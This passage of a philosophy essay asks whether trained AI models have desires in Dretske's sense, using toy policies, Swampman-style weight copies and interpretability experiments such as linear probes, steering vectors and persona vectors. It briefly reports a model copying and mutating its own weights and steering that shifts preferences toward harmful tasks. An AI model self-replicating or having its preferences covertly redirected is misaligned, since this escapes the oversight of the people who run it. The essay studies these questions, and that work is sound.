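Suppose the policy also has a second unit, with its own weight, that is active only in the dark. Pressing in the dark brings no food, so this weight stays at 0 and the chance of pressing in the dark stays at one half. If the food had come in the dark instead, the second weight would have grown. So what each unit's activity correlates with and when the reward comes together explain which unit the training recruited.

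Whatever makes a press in the light worth 1 plays the role that Dretske gives to desire. If that number had been 0, training would have changed nothing, just as rewarding a rat with food changes nothing if the rat is indifferent to food. Hunger plays this role in the rat, but in the example it is played by a line in the training program, which is not part of the policy.

On a third trial, the light comes on and activates the unit. The weight of 0.88 makes the chance of pressing 0.71, and a random draw comes out in favor of pressing, so the policy presses. The two earlier rewards explain why the chance is 0.71 and not 0.50, but they are not part of this calculation. The chance would be the same if someone had typed 0.88 into the file.

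### Does this explain the single act?

Many critics have said that Dretske explained the wrong thing. As Figdor (2003) describes the complaint in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, Dretske explained why a type of mental state causes one type of movement and not another, but we wanted to know how the content of a mental state, meaning what it is about, plays a part each time the state causes a particular movement. In the policy's case, we have explained the 0.88 but not the third press.

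The complaint is partly unfair, since a structuring cause can also help cause a particular event. If someone cuts a car's brake line on Monday and the car crashes on Friday, the cutting helped cause the crash. But when a man says he went to the kitchen because he wanted a beer, he means that he wanted one then, not that beer had become rewarding to him at some earlier time.

Figdor replies by extending Dretske's own view of behavior to mental states. Dretske did not reduce behavior to bodily movement, and Figdor argues that the same nonreductive approach lets the content of a mental state play the causal role that the critics asked about. A desire would then help cause the single act. But her reply depends on the claim that a higher-level property can be a cause alongside its basis, which the exclusion principle denies, so anyone who accepts that principle is unlikely to be convinced.

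Ludwig also objects on the basis of what he calls the plasticity of behavior. If a man believes that someone has insulted him, he may do nothing, return the insult or start planning revenge, depending on what else he believes and wants. The belief doesn't always lead to the same movement, so learning could not have built a single link between the belief and a movement. A defender of Dretske could say that learning gives the belief a flexible role instead of a fixed output. Ludwig replies that simple reinforcement is then no longer a model of how learning does this, and he doubts that there is a coherent substitute.

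Neural networks make his doubt look less serious. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so the effect of one unit's activation can depend on thousands of others. Simple feedback can therefore shape a state that leads to different outputs in different circumstances. But this also makes it harder to say that training recruited that one state because of what it indicates.

### Was it the meaning that did the structuring?

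Kim thought that Dretske had not escaped the exclusion problem. His paper *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, which first appeared in 1991, treats Dretske's question as part of the general problem of how mental states can cause bodily events. Ludwig, who cites Kim for a general statement of the difficulty, says that there are neurophysiological structuring causes as well as neurophysiological triggering causes. In the rat's case, food reached its mouth, chemicals reached its synapses, and a connection grew stronger. If physical events are sufficient to explain the rewiring, the exclusion principle leaves nothing for the rat's desire to contribute, and the problem of how desire could cause the act arises again for the earlier learning.

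Dretske's theory may not have needed to solve this problem. Ludwig reports that Dretske later admitted he had not clearly separated two questions in his book. One is how reasons can explain anything that neurophysiology already explains. The other is how the content of a mental state can matter to behavior if content depends on relations to things outside the body. Dretske agreed that his account should mainly address the second. To answer the first, he could use the idea that causes make a difference to their effects. The policy's weight would have grown the same way on any computer, as long as the unit was active when presses were rewarded. So what the unit's activity correlated with made a difference to the weight, but which computer did the calculation did not.

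Ludwig argues that even then, content comes too late to explain how the state came to cause the movement. On Dretske's theory, a state acquires its content only once the brain has recruited it because of what it indicates, and by then it already causes the movement. The earlier fact that the state indicated the light explains how it came to do so. Dretske answered, in a comment at a 1991 meeting, that the content is still relevant because it points to this earlier fact. Ludwig asks why we should not just mention the earlier fact. This seems a good question about explanations of learning, but not a fatal one, since we often explain things by pointing to their causes indirectly, as when we say that a man has a scar because of an old wound.

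Other critics have argued that indication was not the structuring cause either. In the example, the weight reached 0.88 because on two occasions the unit was active, the policy pressed and a reward followed. Indication requires more, because the unit must never be active when the light is off. If a fault had switched on an unreliable unit at those two moments, its weight would also have reached 0.88. So the structuring causes seem to be particular coincidences of activation, act and reward, not facts about meaning.

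The critics appear to be right about two trials. But over ten thousand, a reliable unit would keep being active when pressing was rewarded, while an unreliable one would often be active when it wasn't. The reliable connection explains why the unit's activity kept coinciding with rewarded pressing, much as the temperature of boiling water explains why some fast molecule was sure to hit the flask. So indication can help explain the outcome of long training even if each adjustment depended only on what happened in one trial.

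It can also be unclear which fact about a state became important because of its history. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies because of their foul taste, and then also avoid viceroys, which only look like monarchs. Lockery and Stich ask whether the bird's inner state represents monarchs, monarchs and viceroys, or only the foul-tasting monarchs. They think Dretske's theory implies the last, since the bird learned only from those. But by the same reasoning, a rat that gets food on only some presses would represent only the flashes of light that came with food, which is hard to believe. If the state instead represents everything that triggers it, the bird can never be wrong.

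A model's training raises the same difficulty for desire. Suppose trainers gave X higher scores for short programs, and the short programs also had fewer functions and pleased the people who scored them. Training might then have produced a desire for short code, for fewer functions or for approval, since the record of rewards is consistent with all three.

### Whose desire was it in training?

The rat was hungry before it learned to press, so its hunger can help explain why it learned. But if X wants short code because short programs scored well in training, the training explains the desire. The trainers, or a program they built, did the scoring that made brevity rewarding.

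In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a set of slides about whether AI systems could have good or bad experiences, Butlin explains that a model may have little to do with its rewards. In a common kind of training, the model processes an input and produces an output before the reward arrives. A program called the optimizer then uses the reward to adjust the model's weights. The reward makes no difference to how the model processed that input, so Butlin concludes that the model does not evaluate the input in response to the reward. It would be similarly odd to say that the model was in a state that made the reward reinforcing, because the optimizer did the reinforcing.

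We could say that Dretske's desire belongs to the model and the optimizer together. A rat's brain also has parts that deliver reward signals and parts that change in response, and we attribute the desire to the whole animal. The comparison is fair during training, but companies usually deploy the model without the optimizer and with its weights fixed. No outcome can then reinforce anything, so the deployed model has no desires of Dretske's kind.

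This may count against Dretske's definition more than against the model. If a drug stopped a thirsty man from learning anything for an hour, he would presumably still want water. He would still tend to go to the tap, even though he would have lost the tendency that Dretske identifies with the desire.

Some models, however, can respond to rewards with their weights fixed. Butlin mentions algorithm distillation, in which the model's input includes a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The model can connect the rewards with the actions and act differently afterwards. Here something in the model itself makes a reward affect its later actions, which is much closer to what Dretske had in mind.

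A model may also have its own internal measure of how well things are going. According to AI Beat (2026), Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov trained language models in a maze and looked for patterns of activation that distinguished rewarded routes from punished ones. They found that the models already had this contrast, and that reinforcement learning used it instead of creating it. If so, reinforcement learning explains why this state came to affect the models' choices, but something earlier must explain why they had it.

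An existing desire can also influence what a model learns next, because a model trained by reinforcement learning gets rewards only for things it does. A policy that starts with a weight of −4.6 presses about once in a hundred trials, so it will usually go many trials before its first reward. Similarly, if X already prefers short code, most of the programs it writes for scoring will be short, and training will mostly select among those. X's desire would then help explain its later weights, though not in the way Dretske proposed.

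### Learning to act for the sake of something later

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) applies Dretske's theory to machines in more detail. On Butlin's reading, the theory sets three conditions for an output to be an action. An inner state must correlate with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce the output when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation.

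Butlin argues that these conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012 that labels pictures, learned to answer "panda" when a certain pattern of activations occurred, because that pattern went with pictures of pandas. It meets all three conditions, but it does not seem to pursue anything. Dretske might have resisted this conclusion. He wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because intelligence has to come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, given that *Explaining Behavior* mentions networks that learn.

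He thinks a system has goals only if it learned to produce outputs for the sake of their later effects. Suppose a machine can take a reward of 0.5 now or open a door, which pays nothing but leads to a lever that pays 1. A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, starting at 0, of how much reward each act will lead to. In a simple version, each new estimate replaces the old one, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The first time the machine opens the door and pulls the lever, its estimate for the lever rises to 1. The next time, its estimate for opening the door also rises to 1, because the door leads to an act with an estimate of 1. After that it chooses the door over the 0.5, having learned to open it because of the reward that comes afterwards.

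AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because its answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Butlin says the same about language models that have only learned to predict the next word in existing text. Reinforcement learning on tasks with several steps could meet his condition. He thinks a system that meets it still has goals after engineers freeze its weights, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

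*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière draw a similar distinction, about meaning rather than goals. They suggest that learning to predict words may not give a model's states any function that involves the world, but that later training to match its outputs to how things are might.

On Butlin's account, then, X could have goals while in use even though it has no desires by Dretske's definition. This result is more plausible, but it makes the model's past essential to whether it has goals now.

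### Copies without a history

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined a perfect physical copy of a man forming by chance in a swamp. This Swampman would walk and talk like the original but would have learned nothing. On a theory like Dretske's, his inner states have no content, and he does nothing for a reason. Ludwig makes a similar point with a less exotic case. If we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain his actions by his reasons, and each of us would certainly do so in our own case.

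Some philosophers accept the strange conclusion. Butlin thinks Swampman would not be an agent at first. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that Nicholas Shea, who also ties content partly to history, agrees that a new Swampman's states would have no settled content. But it is hard to believe that Swampman would not want water if he went looking for it, drank it and said how thirsty he had been.

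Neural networks have real duplicates, so we don't have to imagine them. A company normally runs many copies of a model at once, and the copies that users deal with may never have been trained themselves. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model writes a program that copies the model's own weights, mutates them and saves the result as its offspring, with no training in between. Engineers also average the weights of different models, or change particular weights by hand. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a model is prompted to write the weights themselves, and every weight that its answer leaves out stays at zero.

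An exact copy of the trained policy differs from Swampman because the original's history explains what the copy does. The copy has a weight of 0.88 because the original did, and the original had that weight because pressing in the light earned reward. So copying a file seems to preserve the structuring cause.

But Butlin's view makes this difficult to say. He discusses a system that learns, by imitation, to make the same choices as a system trained on rewards. He denies that the imitator is an agent, because the value of later rewards affected its training only through the examples it imitated. The value of later rewards also affects a copied file only through the original. If this indirect connection is not enough for the imitator, it is hard to see why it is enough for the copy. And if it is not enough for the copy, a user who deals only with copies never deals with an agent. It would be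 odd to conclude this from how companies store files.

Merged weights are a harder case. Suppose a second policy went through the same two trials but got −1 for each press. Its weight would fall to −0.50 and then to about −1.12. Averaging its final weight with the first policy's gives about −0.12, which corresponds to a 47% chance of pressing. The two histories and the averaging fully explain this number. But no training favored pressing 47% of the time, so the merged policy has a structuring cause without having learned its tendency.

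Random mutation further weakens the connection with learning. If a mutation gave a model a taste for short code, nothing about short code would explain the change. If models with this taste then left more copies because they scored better, selection would explain why the taste spread. Daniel Dennett objected to Dretske that it is unclear why learning should matter and evolution or design should not. One answer is that if evolution and design mattered too, plants and thermostats would count as agents. The scarlet gilia's flowers change color at the height of summer because of how the plant evolved, and nobody thinks it acts for reasons. But a model that plans, writes programs and answers objections is very different from a plant, whether its weights came from training or from mutation.

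If an engineer sets the weight in a new policy to 0.88 by hand, her reasons explain why the policy presses more often in the light, just as the electrician's reasons explain the thermostat's behavior. The hand-set policy and the trained one have the same dispositions, so a dispositionalist should attribute the same desires to both, if either is complex enough to have any. Dispositionalism seems better for explaining what the policies do now, because the same weight leads to the press in both. Dretske's theory is more useful for explaining why that weight is there.

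The history of the weights is also evidence about how a system will behave in untested cases. If we know that trainers rewarded X for short programs in twenty programming languages, we have some reason to expect it to shorten programs in a twenty-first. An engineer who finds the same habit in a model with hand-written or randomly mutated weights has no such evidence, so she would have to test the model in the new language.

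## When desires are spread over one network, which of them caused the act?

Alice goes to her office one morning. She wants to send some e-mail, which she can do there, and to talk to her research assistant, who she thinks will be in. Either desire could have made her go, but perhaps only the desire to talk to her assistant did.

The example comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). The general point goes back to Donald Davidson, who observed in 1963 that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. He thought this was evidence that reasons are causes. Both of Alice's desires make sense of her trip, so it is hard to see what could distinguish the one she acted on, except that it caused the trip.

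It can matter a lot which desire caused an act. Suppose a manager wants punctual staff and also wants revenge on a worker who reported him for breaking safety rules. If she is often late and he dismisses her, we want to know which desire he acted on.

Anyone who thinks desires are dispositions has to explain this difference, and it is not obvious how. That morning Alice had both dispositions, the circumstances suited both, and both favored going to the office. Knowing how she came to have each desire would not help, since that history could be the same whichever desire moved her.

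### Two dispositions with one manifestation

A glass may be disposed to crack both when knocked and when heated suddenly. If it slips into a sink of very hot water and cracks as it hits the bottom, the stimuli for both dispositions are present. An expert could often tell which disposition was responsible, because cracks from a knock tend to spread from one point, while cracks from sudden heating tend to wander. The two dispositions have the same manifestation only if we describe it roughly, as cracking.

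Alice's desires also differ in the behavior that goes with them. If she went in to see her assistant, she probably chose an hour when he would be there and looked into his room before sitting down at her desk. If he had phoned to say he was ill, she might have stayed at home. A dispositional theory can appeal both to what she did and to what she would have done. But this evidence is better at showing that she had a desire than that she acted on it. She could have set out only for the e-mail and then, passing his door, remembered that she wanted to talk to him.

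Desires can also conflict. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, gives the example of wanting coffee for its taste but also wanting to go without it in order to sleep. She argues that someone in this position has two conflicting dispositions to act, rather than a single disposition that results from combining the desires, and that even ordinary objects can have conflicting dispositions. In *Conflicts of Desire* (2017), she adds that our experience of being torn gives us a reason to believe this.

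If Ashwell is right, one desire can mask another, as politeness masks the party guest's wish to leave. PhilArchive's *Citations of Conflicts of Desire* lists a later paper by Marc Johansen with a theory of dispositions masked by something inside the thing that has them. Masking helps with Alice's case, because it allows her to want to send e-mail even if that desire did nothing that morning. But conflict between desires is easier to notice than agreement. Someone torn about coffee may hover by the machine or pour half a cup, while Alice's walk to the office may look the same whether one desire moved her or both.

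### A network that sorts true sentences from false

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats beliefs and desires as states that have a content, cause behavior, and can come, go and act one at a time. They call this cluster of claims propositional modularity. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may believe that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, and infer that the butler is lying from either belief or from both. Ramsey and colleagues argue mainly about beliefs, but they think the argument extends to desires.

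They trained a small network, Network A, to show how a network could violate propositional modularity. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units (units between the input and the output) and 1 output unit, so it has 68 weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The training set contained 10 true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and 6 false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They encoded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, 8 for the animal and 8 for the feature.

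They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in the training set.

They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of computer model, which stores each fact as a separate item, someone could point to the item that had been missing before. Networks A and B differed in many places, but none of the differences was the added fact. From this they argued as follows:

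1. Common sense assumes that there is usually an answer to the question of which belief or desire led to a given act.
2. In a network like A, many weights take part in every output, and each weight helps store many facts.
3. So it makes no sense to ask whether one stored fact, and not another, played a part in a given output.
4. So if our minds store things in this way, they contain nothing that beliefs and desires could be.

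Ramsey and colleagues claimed that if the best psychological theory turned out to be one in which our minds store things in this way, beliefs and desires would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The theory would also have to describe our psychology itself, not just the machinery that carries it out. They did not claim that our minds do store things in this way.

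Network A seems a poor test of line 3, because it does little like what Alice and Clouseau do. Clouseau has two beliefs that could each lead him to the same conclusion, whereas Network A mostly evaluates one sentence at a time. The nearest it comes to an inference is accepting "Cats have legs". We could find out whether it does so because of "Dogs have legs" or another training sentence by leaving sentences out and training it again. We would then learn about the structuring causes of its answer, but not about what was active when it gave the answer.

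### What lasts and what passes

Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that a network may store its facts separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase only that sentence. They admitted that finding such a scheme in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that one was likely.

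Other critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and a different sentence produces a different set of four numbers. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they rarely think about it.

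Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accept that this disposition lasts, but they think it is the wrong sort of state to be a belief. The disposition to produce one pattern is inseparable from the disposition to produce another, so they see no way for one to have an effect while the other has none.

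Andy Clark appealed to cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups activation patterns by similarity. The standard example was NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. When researchers grouped the average patterns on its 80 hidden units, vowels separated from consonants, and similar sounds were grouped close together. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with different weights after training but much the same groups.

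Clark's reply works best against another of Ramsey and colleagues' complaints, that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" are a "chaotically disjunctive set" with nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. Cluster analysis shows that networks can share an arrangement of activations even when their weights look quite different. But it doesn't show that the groups it finds cause anything, because the patterns could fall into neat groups even if nothing later in the network depended on which group a pattern was in.

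In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) argued against inferring shared activity from shared storage. They took the argument to assume that when the units and connections that store one thing are active, everything else stored in them is active too. They built a model and offered it as a counterexample. One reply is that the features of their model that act separately are not really distributed, so the model is not the kind of network the argument was about.

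Clark also proposed a test for which belief caused an act that does not require finding a separate part for each belief. A belief was a cause if the person would not have acted without it. When someone sees a car crash and dials 999, her belief that there has been a crash passes this test, but her belief that cats have fur does not, because she would have called anyway. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replies that the test fails in just the cases that matter. Suppose Clouseau inferred that the butler was lying from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. His belief about the train would then fail Clark's test, even though it was the one he used.

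Stich is right about the simple test, and Alice's trip is open to the same objection. But many accounts of causation have trouble with backup causes, even when everyone agrees on what the actual cause was. If one vandal throws a rock through a window while another stands ready to throw if he misses, the window would have broken without that rock, but everyone agrees that the rock broke it. We need a better test than asking whether the window would have broken anyway.

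### The queen that comes out early

Daniel Dennett denies that desires need matching parts. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes his best-known example. A designer of chess programs said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program, at any level, meant "get the queen out early".

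Cummins describes two ways this could happen. In one, the program checks its pieces from least to most valuable, stopping when it finds an acceptable move, and scores moves partly by how aggressive they are. Few moves are aggressive at the start of a game, so it rejects moves by lesser pieces until it reaches the queen. In the other, the program plays for the center so badly that good opponents can force it to bring out the queen to protect its knights. In that case, Cummins thinks the goal of getting the queen out is really the opponent's.

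Cummins is strict about what counts as an attitude. Even if the program contained the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen", he would say only that it was disposed to deploy the queen early, as a rubber band is disposed to stretch. He would deny that it believed it should, because it could not use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or revise it in the light of evidence. A dispositionalist about desire can partly agree, since one narrow habit is not much of a desire, whether or not a line of the program corresponds to it.

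Dennett (1991) argues in *Two Contrasts* that everyday psychology is a craft, not a theory. People predict each other with great skill, as they predict how liquids pour, and can do so even with false views about why it works. If common sense includes no view of how the mind stores things, Network A cannot refute it. Bogdan (1993), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, likewise denies that everyday psychology is committed to any definite architecture of the mind. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a similar comparison with physics, pointing out that quantum theory does not vindicate our ordinary view of medium-sized objects, but that this does not imply that there are no tables.

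These replies make it reasonable to say that distributed desires exist, but they largely fail to answer Davidson's point. Explaining what people do includes asking which reason moved them, as the case of the manager shows. The same question arises for the chess program. Suppose it brings its queen out on the fifth move, and the move also attacks an undefended pawn. We can defend the pawn and see whether the queen still comes out. We can also look at the record of the moves it considered. If it rejected every move by a lesser piece as too passive before it considered the queen, that would be some evidence that it moved the queen out of habit. So the question could have an answer even though no part of the program represents getting the queen out.

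### Three inclinations in nine weights

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if two desires depend on the same weights, one cannot be active while the other is idle, because every run uses those weights. But the activations also depend on the input, so the same weights might let one desire control the output on one run and another desire on the next.

Suppose a small network helps model X decide whether to recommend deleting a function. The deletion can reduce the program's length, remove a risk of errors, or increase the program's speed. Each benefit has a number, which is 0 if the deletion would not provide it. The network receives three sums of these numbers as inputs: length plus risk, risk plus speed, and speed plus length.

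The network's three inputs are length plus risk, risk plus speed, and speed plus length. Each of its three hidden units multiplies one input by 3, subtracts the other two, and replaces a negative result with 0. Unit A triples the first input, B the second, and C the third. The score is the sum of the three activations, and the chance of a recommendation is sigmoid(score − 2), using the sigmoid function from the example of the light and the lever.

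If a deletion would save 1 unit of length and do nothing else, the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. A's activation is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. B's sum is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, so its activation is 0. C's activation is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2. The score is 4, and the chance of a recommendation is 88%. A risk of 1 or a speed of 1 by itself also gives a score of 4. With no benefit, the chance is 12%.

The network therefore has three inclinations, which we can treat, for the sake of argument, as simple desires for short code, safe code and fast code. None of these desires has its own part of the network. Every input combines two benefits, so every weight leading from an input serves two desires. Every hidden unit is also active for two of the three benefits when each occurs alone.

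Here is what happens when speed is 0:

| Length saved | Risk removed | A | B | C | Score | Chance of recommending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 99.8% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 99.8% |

When length is 2 and risk is 1, X is in Alice's position. Either benefit alone would make the recommendation likely, so by Clark's test neither desire is clearly a cause. But changing the risk to any number from 0 to 2 leaves the score at 8, while lowering the length from 2 to 1 reduces it to 4. So on this run, the desire for short code controls the score and the desire for safe code has no effect on it. With the same weights, the desire for safe code controls the score when length is 1 and risk is 2.

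Someone could object that we have changed the program under review, not what X wants. We can also change what X wants, though it takes some care. To remove the desire for short code and leave the other two exactly as they were, we have to change all nine weights between the inputs and the hidden units, as follows:

| Unit | Weights on length + risk, risk + speed, speed + length | After removing the desire for short code |
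|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −1, −1 | 2, 0, −2 |
| B | −1, 3, −1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| C | −1, −1, 3 | −2, 0, 2 |

Length now cancels out. A's sum, for example, is 2 × (length + risk) − 2 × (speed + length), which equals 2 × risk − 2 × speed. If length is 2 and risk is 1, the score falls from 8 to 4. A similar change to all nine weights would remove the desire for safe code instead, and the score would stay at 8. So the two desires rest on the same weights, but we can remove each one separately, with different effects on this run.

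Ramsey and colleagues admitted that this kind of hidden scheme, like the scattered sentence in the word processor, would undermine their argument. We found it easily because we designed the network around three known benefits. Experiments are needed to show whether anyone can find such changes in a large trained network.

When length is 2 and the risk rises from 0 to 1, A's activation rises from 4 to 6 and C's falls from 4 to 2, so the score stays at 8. An engineer who looked only at A might wrongly conclude that the desire for safe code was adding to the score. If she switched A off with length at 2 and risk at 1, the score would fall from 8 to 2, but A serves both desires, so she still could not tell which of them had mattered. She would do better to replace all three activations with those from another run. Activations from a run with only a length of 2 keep the score at 8, while those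 from a run with only a risk of 1 lower it to 4.

### When there is no answer

If length and risk are both 2, the score is 8. Removing either desire leaves the score at 8, and removing both lowers it to 0. Only A is active, and the two benefits contribute equally to its sum. Every test that could distinguish the desires gives the same result for both, so nothing about this run could make it true that X acted on one and not the other.

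We could say that X acted on both. Common sense allows this, much as it allows us to say that two rocks broke the same window. But each rock follows its own path, while here both benefits act through a single unit. We could also say that X acted on its overall preference for the deletion, and that none of its more specific desires caused that preference. The difference between these descriptions seems to be verbal, because both imply the same activations and the same results if we changed anything.

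Exact ties are probably rare, but near ties raise a similar difficulty. With length at 2 and risk at 1.9, the desire for short code still controls the score, but removing it lowers the score only from 8 to 7.6 and the chance of a recommendation from 99.8% to 99.6%. So it would be misleading to tell a user that X recommended the deletion because it wanted short code and not because it wanted safe code, even though the desire for short code was in control.

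There may also be no answer to which desire caused the act when the desires are too similar. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel raises what he calls the Problem of Causal Specification against the view that each belief is a separate inner representation. A woman gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, that there are at least three bottles, and so on almost without end. It would be absurd to look inside her head for the exact set of these beliefs that caused her to get up.

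We could describe X's desire for short code just as finely, as a desire for fewer lines, for fewer characters, or for programs that fit on one screen. A program can satisfy one of these desires and not another, since a program with few lines can have very long ones. But the network has only one number for length, so when a deletion would reduce both the lines and the characters, nothing in the network could make one of these desires the cause and not the other. Alice's desires are less alike, since she could send her e-mail with her assistant away, or talk to him with the computers down. We can therefore reasonably expect that there is usually an answer about which desire caused her to go to the office.

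## What do experiments on weights and activations show?

We designed the nine-weight network around known desires, but nobody designs a large language model that way. Researchers have to search a trained model for something that might be the basis of a desire, then test whether changing it changes what the model does.

### Adding, removing and swapping

Most of these tests treat the activations at one point in a network as a list of numbers, such as 5 and 0 for two units. A direction is another list of the same length, such as 0.6 and 0.8. To find how far the activations lie along this direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Researchers use a calculation of this kind, called a linear probe, to estimate some quantity from the activations, such as how much a model likes a task.

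To steer the network by 5 along the direction, we add 5 × 0.6 = 3 to the first activation and 5 × 0.8 = 4 to the second. The activations become 8 and 4, and the reading rises from 3 to 8. To remove the direction, we subtract 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from the first activation and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from the second. The activations become 3.2 and −2.4, and the reading falls to 0. Both operations change both units, so a direction can affect behavior without belonging to any one unit.

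If a model shows a trait when we add a direction, the direction is enough to produce the trait, given the rest of the network. If the trait disappears when we remove the direction, the trait depended on it, at least for those inputs. If the trait survives, it may still have depended on the direction until we removed it, with a backup producing the trait afterward.

Researchers usually find a direction by comparing runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the example of a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. The model processes the question twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. The difference between the two sets of activations, over 250 such samples, gives a direction for short-sightedness. Persona vectors, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025 work from Anthropic, are directions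 for character traits such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure can extract one from just a written description of the trait.

Swapping puts activations from one run into another, as we did with the three hidden units of the small network. Researchers can also change the weights. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a small set of examples, while weight arithmetic directly adds numbers to the weights or subtracts them.

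### A maze with two goals

An early experiment used a network with only 3.5 million weights, which guides an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. Using three distances in each maze, they predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent seems to have two dispositions that can conflict, one to go to the cheese and one to go to the corner, and nearby cheese tends to trigger the first.

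About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels. In 11 of them, the high values followed the cheese around the maze. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

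This comes close to the comparison that List and Menzies recommend. The researchers varied the exact activations but kept the cheese location they indicated the same, and the move usually stayed the same too. So the move depended mostly on the location the channels indicated, not on the exact activations. The match is imperfect, because the move still changed in 11% of cases. The 60% of cases in which a new location made no difference are less of a problem, since the agent may have been heading for the corner anyway, or the same move may have suited both locations.

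Mini and colleagues could also often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by setting the corresponding activation, one of 32,768, to 5.5. But moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

The paper calls these channels goal representations, but they seem more like beliefs than desires. If someone convinces a thirsty man that the tap is in the garden, he goes there, but his thirst has not changed. Editing a channel likewise seems to change the place the agent treats as the cheese's location. Whatever makes the agent move toward that place is a better candidate for its desire, and this experiment did not change it.

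### A direction for what a model prefers

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closer to testing a desire. They gave Google's language model Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let it choose which one to do. They calculated a score for each task from these choices and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at about 0.87 on new tasks and about 0.83 on topics left out of the probe's training.

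They then used the probe's direction to steer the model's choices. In each of 150 pairs of tasks, they added the direction to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's. When the change was 6% of the typical size of the activations, the model chose the task with the added direction about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. They tried each pair in both orders, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose the range of strengths to report after seeing the results, but this could hardly explain so large a difference.

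The same direction worked for tasks on many topics, both harmful and harmless, so the effect depended on a direction that many inputs share, not on an exact set of activations. But the direction seems to represent something like overall liking, not a desire for anything in particular. In the nine-weight network, length, risk and speed all contributed to one score. If we had raised that score by hand, X would have recommended the deletion, but we would not have given X a desire for short code. Steering along the preference direction may be similar.

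A particular desire may then be a tendency for activations along the shared direction to rise when certain subjects come up. When the researchers put "you adore cheese" in the input, the probe's readings rose for tasks about cheese. Across many such instructions, the readings correlated with the changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. If this is how the model works, a desire for cheese and a desire for short code could be spread over different but overlapping weights and still affect choices through the same last stage.

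The same direction can play a role in opposite desires. Gilg and colleagues prompted the model to play several characters, including an evil one whose preferences were, if anything, the reverse of the default assistant's. Although the probe was trained only on the assistant, its scores for harmful tasks were lower than for harmless ones when the model played the assistant, and higher when it played the evil character. Steering changed the choices of all six characters tested, moving the average rate at which they chose the favored task from about 5% to about 95%. So the direction seems to represent how well a task suits the current character's preferences.

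In 2026, researchers also looked for states that resemble emotions. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found activation patterns for emotion concepts that predict which options a model says it prefers. Changing these patterns changed the model's preferences and behavior.

### How bad advice about cars produces malice

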